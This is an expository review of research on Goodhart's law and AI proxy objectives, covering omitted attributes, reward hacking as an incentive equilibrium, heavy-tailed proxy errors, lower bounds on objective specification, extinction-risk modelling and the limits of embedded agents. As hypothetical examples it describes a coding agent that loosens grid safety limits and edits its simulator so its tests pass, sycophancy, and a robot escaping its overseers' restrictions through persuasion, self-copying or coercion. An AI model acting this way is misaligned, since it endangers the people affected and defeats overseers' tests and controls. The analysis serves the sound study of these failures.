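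Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible V has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Minimal Balance implies that optimising U cannot end at the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present state. Actual Balance implies that optimising U eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

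The square-root greenhouse satisfies Minimal Balance because the best split is even. It satisfies Actual Balance if the growers start with any split that uses all ten units and leaves both heat and light above zero. If the growers start with only one unit of each, V is 2, and the controller raises it to 3.16 even though it turns the lamps off. As in *Constructing Goodhart*, the harm depends on people already using their resources fairly well.

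Both of Neth's conditions depend only on how V ranks states (Minimal Balance uses only the top of the ranking), so they also apply when V has a floor. The conditions contain most of the conclusion. If every feasible world without some omitted attribute is worse than ours, and the optimiser ends up in such a world, the rest is easy to prove. The argument then depends on whether Actual Balance is true of a particular proxy. Neth defends it by arguing that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. He also stresses that the results concern the long run and do not establish how soon the harm begins.

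A more basic objection is that the model assumes only the resource limit links the attributes. It requires an increase in any attribute to use more resources, so trade-offs eventually become unavoidable. In practice, many of the things people value rise and fall together across the states an AI can easily reach. An AI chooses actions rather than attributes, and one action may affect many attributes. If lamps were the greenhouse's only source of heat, a controller that pursued warmth would also provide light. The more valued attributes a proxy includes, the harder it should be to sacrifice the rest. An incomplete proxy could then be good enough for an AI of limited ability.

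However, a more capable AI has more ways to separate things that used to go together, so the tolerable error in its proxy shrinks. Once the growers install heaters, the controller can provide warmth without light. It also has a reason to do so, because light uses power that would otherwise raise U. Neth suggests this is why correlations disappear under optimisation. The optimistic view therefore holds only if the correlations persist in every state the AI can reach, or if the designers improve their proxies faster than the tolerable error shrinks. The pessimistic view holds only if the AI can eventually reduce omitted attributes without losing what it measures. The theorems do not establish which premise is true.

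### The same problem in the economics of incentives

Economists had studied omitted attributes long before, in employment contracts. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems trained using a reward model or some other form of evaluation.

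In their version, the AI divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. Each dimension has a true weight w, and each evaluated dimension also has a reward weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 is how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' real objective, drives the AI's behaviour. The AI acts as if an evaluated dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an omitted one had weight (1 − λ)w. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI pursues only the proxy, which corresponds to λ = 1.

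In the square-root greenhouse, let both true weights and the reward weight on heat equal 1. With λ = 0.5, light counts half as much as heat, and the controller chooses eight units of heating and two of light, for a V of 4.24. With λ = 0.9, it chooses about 9.9 and 0.1, for a V of 3.46. Wang and Huang prove that the outcome is worse than the best possible one for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. They do not prove that it is worse than the starting point, and it can be better. Growers who had used one unit of heating and nine of light, for a V of 4.00, would be better off with the controller at λ = 0.5.

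When the model is applied to AI, developers can also use it to predict which dimensions will suffer. They can compute how a reward model's score responds to small changes in a reply, whereas an employer usually cannot tell exactly how a bonus scheme responds to each aspect of a worker's performance. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each dimension, which is the weight the AI acts on divided by the true weight. For instance, if human raters struggle to tell unwelcome correct answers from pleasing wrong ones, the reward model may give users' satisfaction too much weight. Satisfaction then has a high index, and Wang and Huang predict sycophancy. To calculate the index, developers also need the true weights, which Wang and Huang propose estimating from experts or user studies, but these estimates are imperfect evidence of V.

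The index is also less informative than Wang and Huang claim, because one dimension's index is meaningful only in comparison with the others. They say an evaluated dimension gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight, but the greenhouse is a counterexample. If λ is 0.5 and the reward weight on heat is 0.9, the index is 0.95 for heat and 0.5 for light. Heating still gets 7.8 units instead of the ideal 5, because the controller underweights light even more.

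Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools. Each pair of tools that can interact adds at least one new way for work to go wrong, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. But this argument only counts dimensions, and most of them might matter very little. Wang and Huang also reject the suggestion that a single reward model could judge a whole piece of work at once, because one score supplies only one dimension of feedback. But V is also a single number, and an evaluation is a poor proxy when it fails to respond to things that matter, however many numbers it returns.

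### Errors with heavy tails

Even a proxy that leaves nothing out can become useless under selection if its errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this with a proxy U = V + E, where V is the true value and E is the error, at first assuming that E is independent of V. They keep the top fraction of options by U and examine the correlation between U and V among them. As the fraction shrinks, this correlation goes to about zero under the weak form of Goodhart's law and becomes negative under the strong form.

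The table shows how the error's tail decides between the two when V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It compares a standard normal error, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability x^(−2.5).

| Options kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, exponential error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
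| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| U above 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| U above 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| U above 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

To score above 10, a perfect option (V = 1) needs an error above 9, and a worthless one (V = 0) needs an error above 10. With a normal error, the perfect option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so the options that pass are mostly good ones. With the exponential error, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass at every threshold from 1 upwards, so raising the threshold further doesn't change the proportion of good options among those that pass. With the power-law error, it is only 1.3 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and 1.03 times at 100. Nearly every option that passes does so because of an error large enough to carry almost any option over the threshold.

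About one option in 280 scores above 10 with the power-law error, but only about one in 10²⁰ does with the normal error. Finding one in the normal case would typically mean examining more options than any practical search could.

The correlation becomes negative because a power-law error that exceeds a large threshold exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. Among options scoring above 10 in the example, the worthless ones have an average U of 16.7 and the perfect ones 16.0, because the worthless ones needed larger errors to score above 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this harmful, and it is worse than stopping earlier, since average V falls from 0.64 back to 0.50. It does not fall below 0.50, its value before any selection, because the error is independent of V.

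When V also follows a power law, the result depends on whether V or the error has the heavier tail. An extreme total usually comes from one extreme term, which is more likely to be the one with the heavier tail. If this is V, the correlation among the top options approaches one, and stronger selection keeps increasing V. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, though this can require very strong selection, about one option in four million in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples.

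A good correlation between a proxy and V over all options does little to show that selecting only the top few is safe. From their bounded-goal examples, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that the fraction kept should not be smaller than the standard deviation of the error divided by the standard deviation of V. By this rule, a proxy that correlates with V at 0.99 can be used to select the top 14% of options but no smaller fraction, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

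El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, U and V have a correlation of 0.8. The highest V of any version is 56,539, but the version with the highest U has a V of only 986. They offer the simulation as a reason to think that feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce very large errors, which tests on fixed data would miss, though they consider it too simple to be compelling evidence about real systems.

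### Errors that depend on the true objective

The independence assumption keeps V from falling below its unselected average, but it may well be false in practice. Suppose the growers' prediction program has a bug that returns far too high a temperature for some schedules. If the bug affects schedules at random, choosing the one with the highest prediction amounts to choosing at random. But if it mostly affects schedules that run the heaters far beyond their usual range, choosing the highest prediction selects a schedule that would kill the crop.

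El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection on a proxy can drive the average true value, V, of the selected options to minus infinity. In their construction, the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. Checking that the proxy is right on average, and equally noisy for good and bad options, would therefore not reveal the danger.

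Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence in more detail in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When V and E are jointly normal, even if they are correlated, and V has the larger variance, average V keeps rising in proportion to U. The correlation between U and V among the top options still goes to zero, but average V doesn't fall, so they call this case benign. The variance condition ensures that U and V are positively correlated at the start. Without it, a strongly negative covariance between V and E could make V fall as U rises, but then the growers could already see from their records that U was a bad proxy.

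In the other case, V is exponentially distributed and the error follows a power law but tends to be large when V is small. Selecting for U now picks options with huge errors, and their V is close to zero, its lowest possible value. V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse when V and the error depend on each other. With one choice of scale, an option that scores above 10 has an expected V of roughly 1/100 if the error's density falls as the inverse third power of its size, and roughly 1/1,000 if it falls as the inverse fourth.

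Majka and El-Mhamdi also change the definitions. They call the law "strong" only when V goes to its minimum, and "weak" when V stays below its maximum. By their definition, the power-law column in the table above is weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang count it as strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi also note that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A separate workshop paper, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of goodhart's law*, concludes that a model that learns without accounting for the causal structure of its data can end up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. It distinguishes three causal structures, one of which is a hidden common cause.

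### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that if optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm, designers cannot know beforehand where that point is. Nobody can write V down, so nobody can calculate the distribution of U − V or compare its tail with V's. Even a well-chosen objective would not solve the problem, because a trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly. They consider the strong form of the law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

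The claim about ignorance is the better supported of the two. Growers can inspect the distribution of U, but a heavy tail might come from V, in which case selecting hard is a good idea. A light tail would not prove they are safe either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that U can look well behaved while V has a long tail of terrible outcomes. The error U − V is then enormous exactly where V is terrible, so capping the score does not remove the risk. The growers could judge V directly for a sample of schedules, but they would learn little about the best of a million from a few hundred.

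The claim about the default needs a further premise, that the error usually has a heavier tail than V when human preferences are complex. Maier and colleagues support this premise by noting that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a reason for concern, but the theorems they rely on assume distributions and do not show which ones real systems have. The omission theorems do not fill this gap, because they assume that the AI can trade omitted attributes away. They also do not determine how much designers would have to specify to prevent the harm, which is closer to the subject of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026).

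Someone also has to decide where to set a limit on optimisation. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but people who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell how large a margin is enough. Neth prefers to optimise while watching the results, and to stop when they get worse. People then need to know only whether V is rising or falling, so they don't have to forecast the breaking point or measure V exactly. They do have to notice a decline in time, attribute it to the right cause, and be able to switch the system off. In the logarithmic greenhouse, V falls by one as heating rises from five to nine units, then by more than two over the next 0.9 units. If the crop takes a few weeks to show the damage, the plants may still look healthy to the growers when the controller makes that last change.

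## Theorems on how much a designer must specify to make strong optimisation safe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy treat writing an objective as a communication problem. The designers have preferences that the AI does not know, and they can send it only a limited amount of information before it starts to optimise. The paper proves a lower bound on how much information they must send.

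### Two baselines and a threshold

In the paper's model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as everything that happens in the greenhouse over a winter. A policy is a full plan of action, and the environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true objective V assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy U also scores outcomes. The designers fix U first. The AI then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average U.

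Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is the "contemporary value", the best average V that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without information about the environment or V. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and stays there. It achieves nothing, but it also does no harm, because causing serious harm takes skill.

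The "primordial value" is the average V when a fully capable AI maximises a scoring function that contains no information about V. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images an untrained network happened to score highly, which would probably be terrible for people. The authors expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be well above it.

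The paper then sets a threshold between the two baselines and calls any average performance below it catastrophic. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so the formal definition also covers mild losses. Whether such a loss is catastrophic in the ordinary sense depends on the size of the gap between the baselines. The paper uses informal examples, such as the robot, to support the size of that gap.

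In a longer example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as it is. If it acts at random, it will rarely write a change that anyone accepts. But suppose it skilfully optimises a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

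### The lower bound

Theorem 1 uses the mutual information between V and U, written I(V; U), which is the number of bits that knowing U reveals about V. This cannot exceed the length of the message from which the AI constructs U, whether the message is computer code, a written constitution or a set of human choices. If the average V is to reach the threshold t, then

I(V; U) ≥ D(t ‖ b) / p.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To find an outcome's attainability, take the highest probability with which an AI that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, and average this over the environments it might face. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V when the AI optimises an uninformative score. The KL factor is

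D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)),

which is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b.

The paper first proves a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), a fraction b of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a random label from 1 to L. One label is then drawn at random, and the AI can attain only the outcomes with that label, so p = 1/L. Since the designers fix U before the draw, U has to rank a safe outcome first in each of the L groups. For a group's top-ranked outcome to be safe with probability t instead of b, U must contain at least D(t ‖ b) bits about that group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group gives no information about the other groups, so the bit requirements add up across groups.

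U must therefore cover every contingency. Suppose the growers write their scoring rule in autumn, when a million different winters are possible and each would allow different harvests. The rule must identify a good harvest for every winter, although only one winter will happen.

With t = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the KL factor is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.3 bits. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so designers who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible.

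### Why the length of an outcome does not matter

Marklund and colleagues believe real cases need far more information. An outcome for the coding agent is a long record of prompts, data and logs, and they suggest specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

However, the length of an outcome does not appear in the theorem. The KL factor depends on how rare good outcomes are, as the paper's analysis shows. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, and the designers and the AI share a randomly ordered list of all outcomes. The designers can identify a safe outcome by sending its position on the list, which takes about eight bits on average, even if each outcome fills a terabyte.

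The table keeps t at 0.5 and p at one in a million, and varies b, which in the simple case is the share of outcomes that are safe.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | KL factor | Lower bound on the information in U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9.0 bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 18.9 bits | 2.4 megabytes |
| 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 497 bits | 62 megabytes |
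| 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion | 1 terabyte | 1 million terabytes |

The KL factor gives the paper's figure only if a safe outcome is as unlikely as 16 trillion coin tosses all landing heads. Safe outcomes could be that rare if each is a long record in which a great many separate things must go right. For example, almost no random sequence of temperatures would keep the greenhouse above 5 °C in every hour of a long winter, but the growers can state that requirement in one line. When outcomes are bad because they break one of many simple rules, designers can write down the rules without listing the outcomes. The theorem excludes this shortcut by assuming that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another.

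### The premises behind the bound

Theorem 2 partly relaxes this independence assumption. It divides outcomes into known cells, where V is the same throughout a cell and unrelated between cells. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help the designers much. In a deterministic world, if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to attain than any single outcome in it.

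The bound is much lower if similar outcomes are not attainable together. For example, a particular hour-by-hour temperature record may be impossible in most winters, even though some "mild and steady" record is possible in nearly all of them. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable independently with a probability of one in a million. The chance that the AI can attain at least one of them is about 63%. With the earlier values of t and b, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Four bits might not be enough, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the theorem would no longer show that the task is hard.

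Both theorems also assume that V is independent of what is attainable, so the AI cannot learn anything about people's preferences from the possibilities its world offers. In reality, people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, and an AI could learn something about their preferences by looking at a greenhouse they built.

The model's AI also judges a policy only by its outcomes. The paper calls such objectives consequentialist. Deontological objectives instead assess actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. A rule against editing the simulator would also be deontological. The paper focuses on consequentialist objectives because they let designers reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, that they do not know how to achieve themselves.

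In the simple case, designers must provide most of the information because U is assumed to be fixed in advance. If they could wait until they knew which group was attainable, they would need to provide information about that group alone, and the minimum would be 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI should keep learning people's preferences while it operates. Designers could respond to what they see it do, the AI could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from its surroundings what people want. The paper does not establish when this would prevent catastrophe, and this approach requires people to recognise a bad outcome before it is too late to correct.

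The theorems do not directly describe most current AI systems. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising its training objective while people use it. It might still behave as if it were optimising some objective, a question they leave to later research.

### Goldilocks' Law

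Theorem 3 shows that designers can gain from a proxy that contains very little information. The AI first chooses at random among the policies that look best from a position of ignorance. It then optimises U with a KL penalty for departing from that starting distribution, as in reinforcement learning. Here λ stands for 1/β, and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For any limit on the information in U, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero for which the average V exceeds the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The theorem is named Goldilocks' Law because the optimisation must be neither too weak nor too strong.

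The proof uses a U that is a small multiple of V plus independent random noise. As λ rises from zero, the average V initially increases at a rate proportional to the variance of V among the starting policies, so a small enough amount of optimisation must help.

Suppose 990 of the growers' 1,000 heating schedules lead to the same ordinary winter, in which the crop lives (V = 1). The other ten lead to ten different extreme conditions, each of which kills the crop (V = 0). For each of these eleven results, U equals 0.1 × V plus a separate standard normal error.

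| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance that the crop dies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.998% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 89% |

Unlimited optimisation is disastrous because the ten extremes have ten chances of getting a large positive error, while the ordinary winter has one. When the controller looks only for the highest score, it doesn't matter how many schedules lead to the ordinary winter. The previous section's argument that independent errors cannot make selection worse than a random choice relied on each schedule having a separate error. Here U scores results, so the 990 schedules that lead to the ordinary winter share one error.

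The best possible improvement in this example is tiny. Theorem 3 guarantees that some improvement exists, but not that it is large enough to matter or that anyone can find the right λ. It also relies on a proxy constructed from V, with noise that is independent of V. Designers have no way to ensure that their own errors are independent of V.

### Whether a solvable model can settle the question of extinction

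*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a mathematical model must contain to be informative about the most extreme form of proxy failure. It defines Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it without limit. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns only unlimited optimisation, so it does not predict that extinction will happen. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a related series of forum posts, points out that a person can accept the hypothesis and still doubt that AI is dangerous if they expect the necessary level of optimisation to be unattainable.

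Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a rocket aimed at the Moon. Somebody objects that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. Testing this objection doesn't require a model that is accurate in every respect, but the model must include the Moon's motion. They apply the same reasoning to a four-step argument for extinction. The table lists each step, what a model must include to be useful for testing it, and one of their examples that falls short.

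| Step in the argument | What a model needs | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "harm" are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A wrong goal gives the AI a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The AI can alter or dismantle nearly everything | A virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
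| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
| A powerful AI gets round any restrictions | The AI has at least one of four ways to do so | A model of Earth built inside Minecraft |

The four ways are for the AI to act through other agents, copy itself, interfere with restrictions that are physically part of its world, and use effects its designers did not know about. The paper's example is a robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to carry out its instructions, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or find a way to force its overseer to withdraw the order.

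Separate theorems are meant to support the second step by showing that agents with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to them.

Kovarik and colleagues add that somebody must have designed or chosen the model to be reasonably accurate. For a rigorous theoretical result, an outstanding team of experts should also be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. This is possible for some variants of poker but not for the real world. The other conditions all make a model more complicated and so harder to solve. They conclude that a rigorous theoretical assessment may be exceedingly difficult, while experiments might require building the powerful AI whose danger is in question. The risk could therefore be real but "invisible" to current scientific methods. *Formalising Catastrophic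 Goodhart* conjectures that, with some caveats, the hypothesis is false in every environment simple enough to analyse formally.

This conclusion is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that a model with all these features must be too complex to solve. The requirement to find near-optimal strategies may also be stricter than necessary. Marklund and colleagues prove their bound by counting how much information a safe proxy would need, without finding the best policy in any environment. If their premises hold, the bound applies to complicated environments as well as simple ones.

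But their model does not meet most of the conditions in the table. Its outcomes are abstract points with values attached, so they have no parts for an AI to dismantle, and none represents extinction. The proxy and the list of available policies are outside the environment, so the AI cannot interfere with them. The model also assumes that maximising an arbitrary score leads to very low V, which is close to what the second and third steps of the extinction argument are meant to establish. Theorem 1 therefore mainly concerns the first step, the difficulty of specifying values.

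The theorem is still useful because it isolates the question of how much a designer must specify. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might divide the question of AI risk in this way, into parts simple enough to study separately. The theorem identifies the quantities that matter, much as Neth's conditions do for omitted attributes, but it does not give their values.

Together the two papers give reasons not to put much weight on whether catastrophe has been proved. A rigorous proof that extreme optimisation leads to extinction might be out of reach even if the claim were true, so the lack of one is weak evidence of safety. And a proof that catastrophe follows in an abstract model is only weak evidence of danger until someone has shown that the model's premises resemble the real world. For Theorem 1, that means estimating how often a very capable AI with an arbitrary goal would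 leave people with an acceptable world. Anyone who could make that estimate would already know much of what is needed to judge whether Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is true.

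## Why an agent cannot fully model a world that contains it

The AI in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorems learns exactly how its environment works before it acts, so its only defect is a bad proxy. A physical agent cannot learn that much about a world it is part of, so it will choose plans using forecasts of U that are sometimes wrong. The usual model of an agent without this limitation is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

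### AIXI and the universal prior

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know the environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing the percepts in response to its actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start well ahead of complicated ones. This weighting is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the idea in the 1960s. The probability of a series of percepts, given the actions, is

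the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions.

AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and percepts up to some horizon, assuming that it will choose well at each later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. With ten possible actions, ten possible percepts and a horizon of ten steps, it must consider 10²⁰ futures. In the greenhouse, its reward would be the thermometer score, so AIXI would optimise U almost ideally but have no direct information about V.

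AIXI's predictions come with a strong guarantee, which Demski and Garrabrant explain by comparing hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. We can measure prediction error in bits, where giving a probability of one half to something that happens counts as one bit of error. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the thermometers well, AIXI's total error will exceed that program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the agent runs.

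No computer program can learn to predict well in every computable environment. For any predictor program, someone could write an environment that runs the predictor on the history so far and outputs whichever symbol it rates less likely. This environment is computable, but the predictor would never learn it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) therefore treats AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate. According to *Goedel Machines*, a paper on self-improving programs, AIXI generally needs unlimited computation for every new input.

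AIXI is dualistic because it considers only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) adds that AIXI treats its own policy as fixed, as if nothing in the environment could overwrite it. If the greenhouse's misting system soaked the computer, AIXI could learn that low rewards follow a soaking, but it could not represent a world in which the soaking changes how it chooses.

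Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains intelligence by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. Nobody can run AIXI, but that alone is not their objection, since a theory can be useful without being practical. An embedded agent has problems that AIXI does not have, so approximating AIXI more closely would not necessarily solve them.

### A memory smaller than the world

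A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states of the world. But the world includes the memory. Suppose the greenhouse controller has n bits, and describing the rest of the greenhouse takes only 100 more. The whole greenhouse then has 2ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁰ possible states, and each state of the memory has to stand for about 10³⁰ of them on average. Adding memory does not reduce this number, because the new memory is also part of the greenhouse.

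The world may still have a short description. A few physical laws could cover an enormous number of facts, and a program can contain a copy of its own source code. A coarse model is also good enough for many purposes, but it can fail when the controller uses it to search for plans. For example, a model that assigns one temperature to all the air in the greenhouse cannot distinguish a schedule that heats the plants from one that heats only the thermometers.

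### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Most guarantees about what a Bayesian agent will come to believe assume realizability, which means that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent too small to store a complete description of its world has little reason to assume realizability holds.

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. It starts with equal belief in each. Every head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every tail halves them. The odds are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. Over many tosses, the proportions of heads and tails become nearly equal, but the difference between their counts tends to grow.

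| Tosses | Average gap between heads and tails | Chance that the agent is over 99.9% sure of one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 99.3% |

At a gap of 80, the agent assigns odds of about 10²⁴ to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The gap returns to zero repeatedly, so the agent keeps swinging between near certainty that the coin favours heads and near certainty that it favours tails.

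The agent's predictions still meet the same guarantee as AIXI's. Over 10,000 tosses, their total log loss is at most one bit higher than that of the better hypothesis. But someone who knew the coin was fair would typically have a loss about 800 bits lower than the agent's.

The harm is greater once the agent acts on its beliefs. Suppose it is offered two bets at each toss, one on heads and one on tails. Each costs $1 and returns $1.80 if it wins. When the agent is sure the coin favours heads, it values the bet on heads at $1.20, although the bet is worth 90 cents. It will nearly always accept one bet and lose ten cents a toss on average. It will never learn to refuse, because neither of its hypotheses describes a coin on which both bets are bad. This is the kind of repeated overestimate that led Demski to withdraw the advice to "just use Bayes" against regressional Goodhart.

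Adding the fair coin to the hypotheses would fix this agent, but a designer can add only what they know is missing. Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be far off, and it may misidentify what causes what, an error that can lead to causal Goodhart.

AIXI's guarantee on predictions does not need realizability, but the known results about its actions do. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its prior, though this is nearly true by definition. It can still do badly in a realizable environment, because it can stop exploring too early. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 proof by Lattimore and Hutter about environments whose long-run value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.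 For any margin smaller than 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is guaranteed to eventually stay within that margin of the best value in all of these environments. Thompson sampling explores more. An agent using it draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current belief, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Its expected shortfall from the best value goes to zero if the truth is among its hypotheses.

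### Predictions that change what they predict

An agent cannot correctly predict some facts about its own world, even with unlimited memory. Suppose the growers read the controller's posted temperature forecast and open the door whenever the forecast is above 25 °C, which keeps the temperature at 20 °C. If the forecast is 25 °C or lower, they leave the door shut and the temperature reaches 30 °C, so every forecast the controller could post is wrong. Likewise, an agent that predicts its own next action and then does the opposite cannot predict that action correctly.

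Some forecasts affect the world and can still come true. If the growers opened the door gradually, so that the afternoon's temperature was 40 minus 0.6 times the forecast, a forecast of 25 °C would be correct. With the sudden switch at 25 °C, no forecast would be. Randomness can make consistent predictions possible again. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could predict each other's moves would have no stable way to play, but if each picks every move with probability 1/3, both can know this and neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it works because the players are told how the others will play. If the players instead have to work this out by simulating each other, the simulations never finish.

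An agent that knows what it will do has trouble evaluating the alternatives. The usual way to value an action is to ask what happens given that the agent takes it. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, that action has probability zero, so calculating the conditional probability of any outcome means dividing zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can go badly wrong when it models its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic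 an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds this proof and takes the $5.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at times it cannot predict, so that it has real experience of every option. But a rare deviation may have different consequences from a settled habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is a good judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee or punish a single random theft, but would not hire an applicant with a policy of stealing.

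### Knowing the laws without their consequences

An agent can also have all the data and the right hypothesis and still not know what will happen. Suppose the controller had the exact laws of physics and the exact state of the greenhouse, but needed a week to calculate tomorrow's temperature. Taking more thermometer readings today would not reduce its uncertainty about tomorrow. Uncertainty about what follows from things the agent already knows is called logical uncertainty.

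Standard probability theory does not account for an agent's uncertainty about what its own beliefs imply, because an ideal Bayesian knows all of these implications. To update on an observation, the agent needs the probability of that observation under each hypothesis. If it has not finished calculating this probability for a hypothesis, it cannot tell whether the observation counts for or against that hypothesis.

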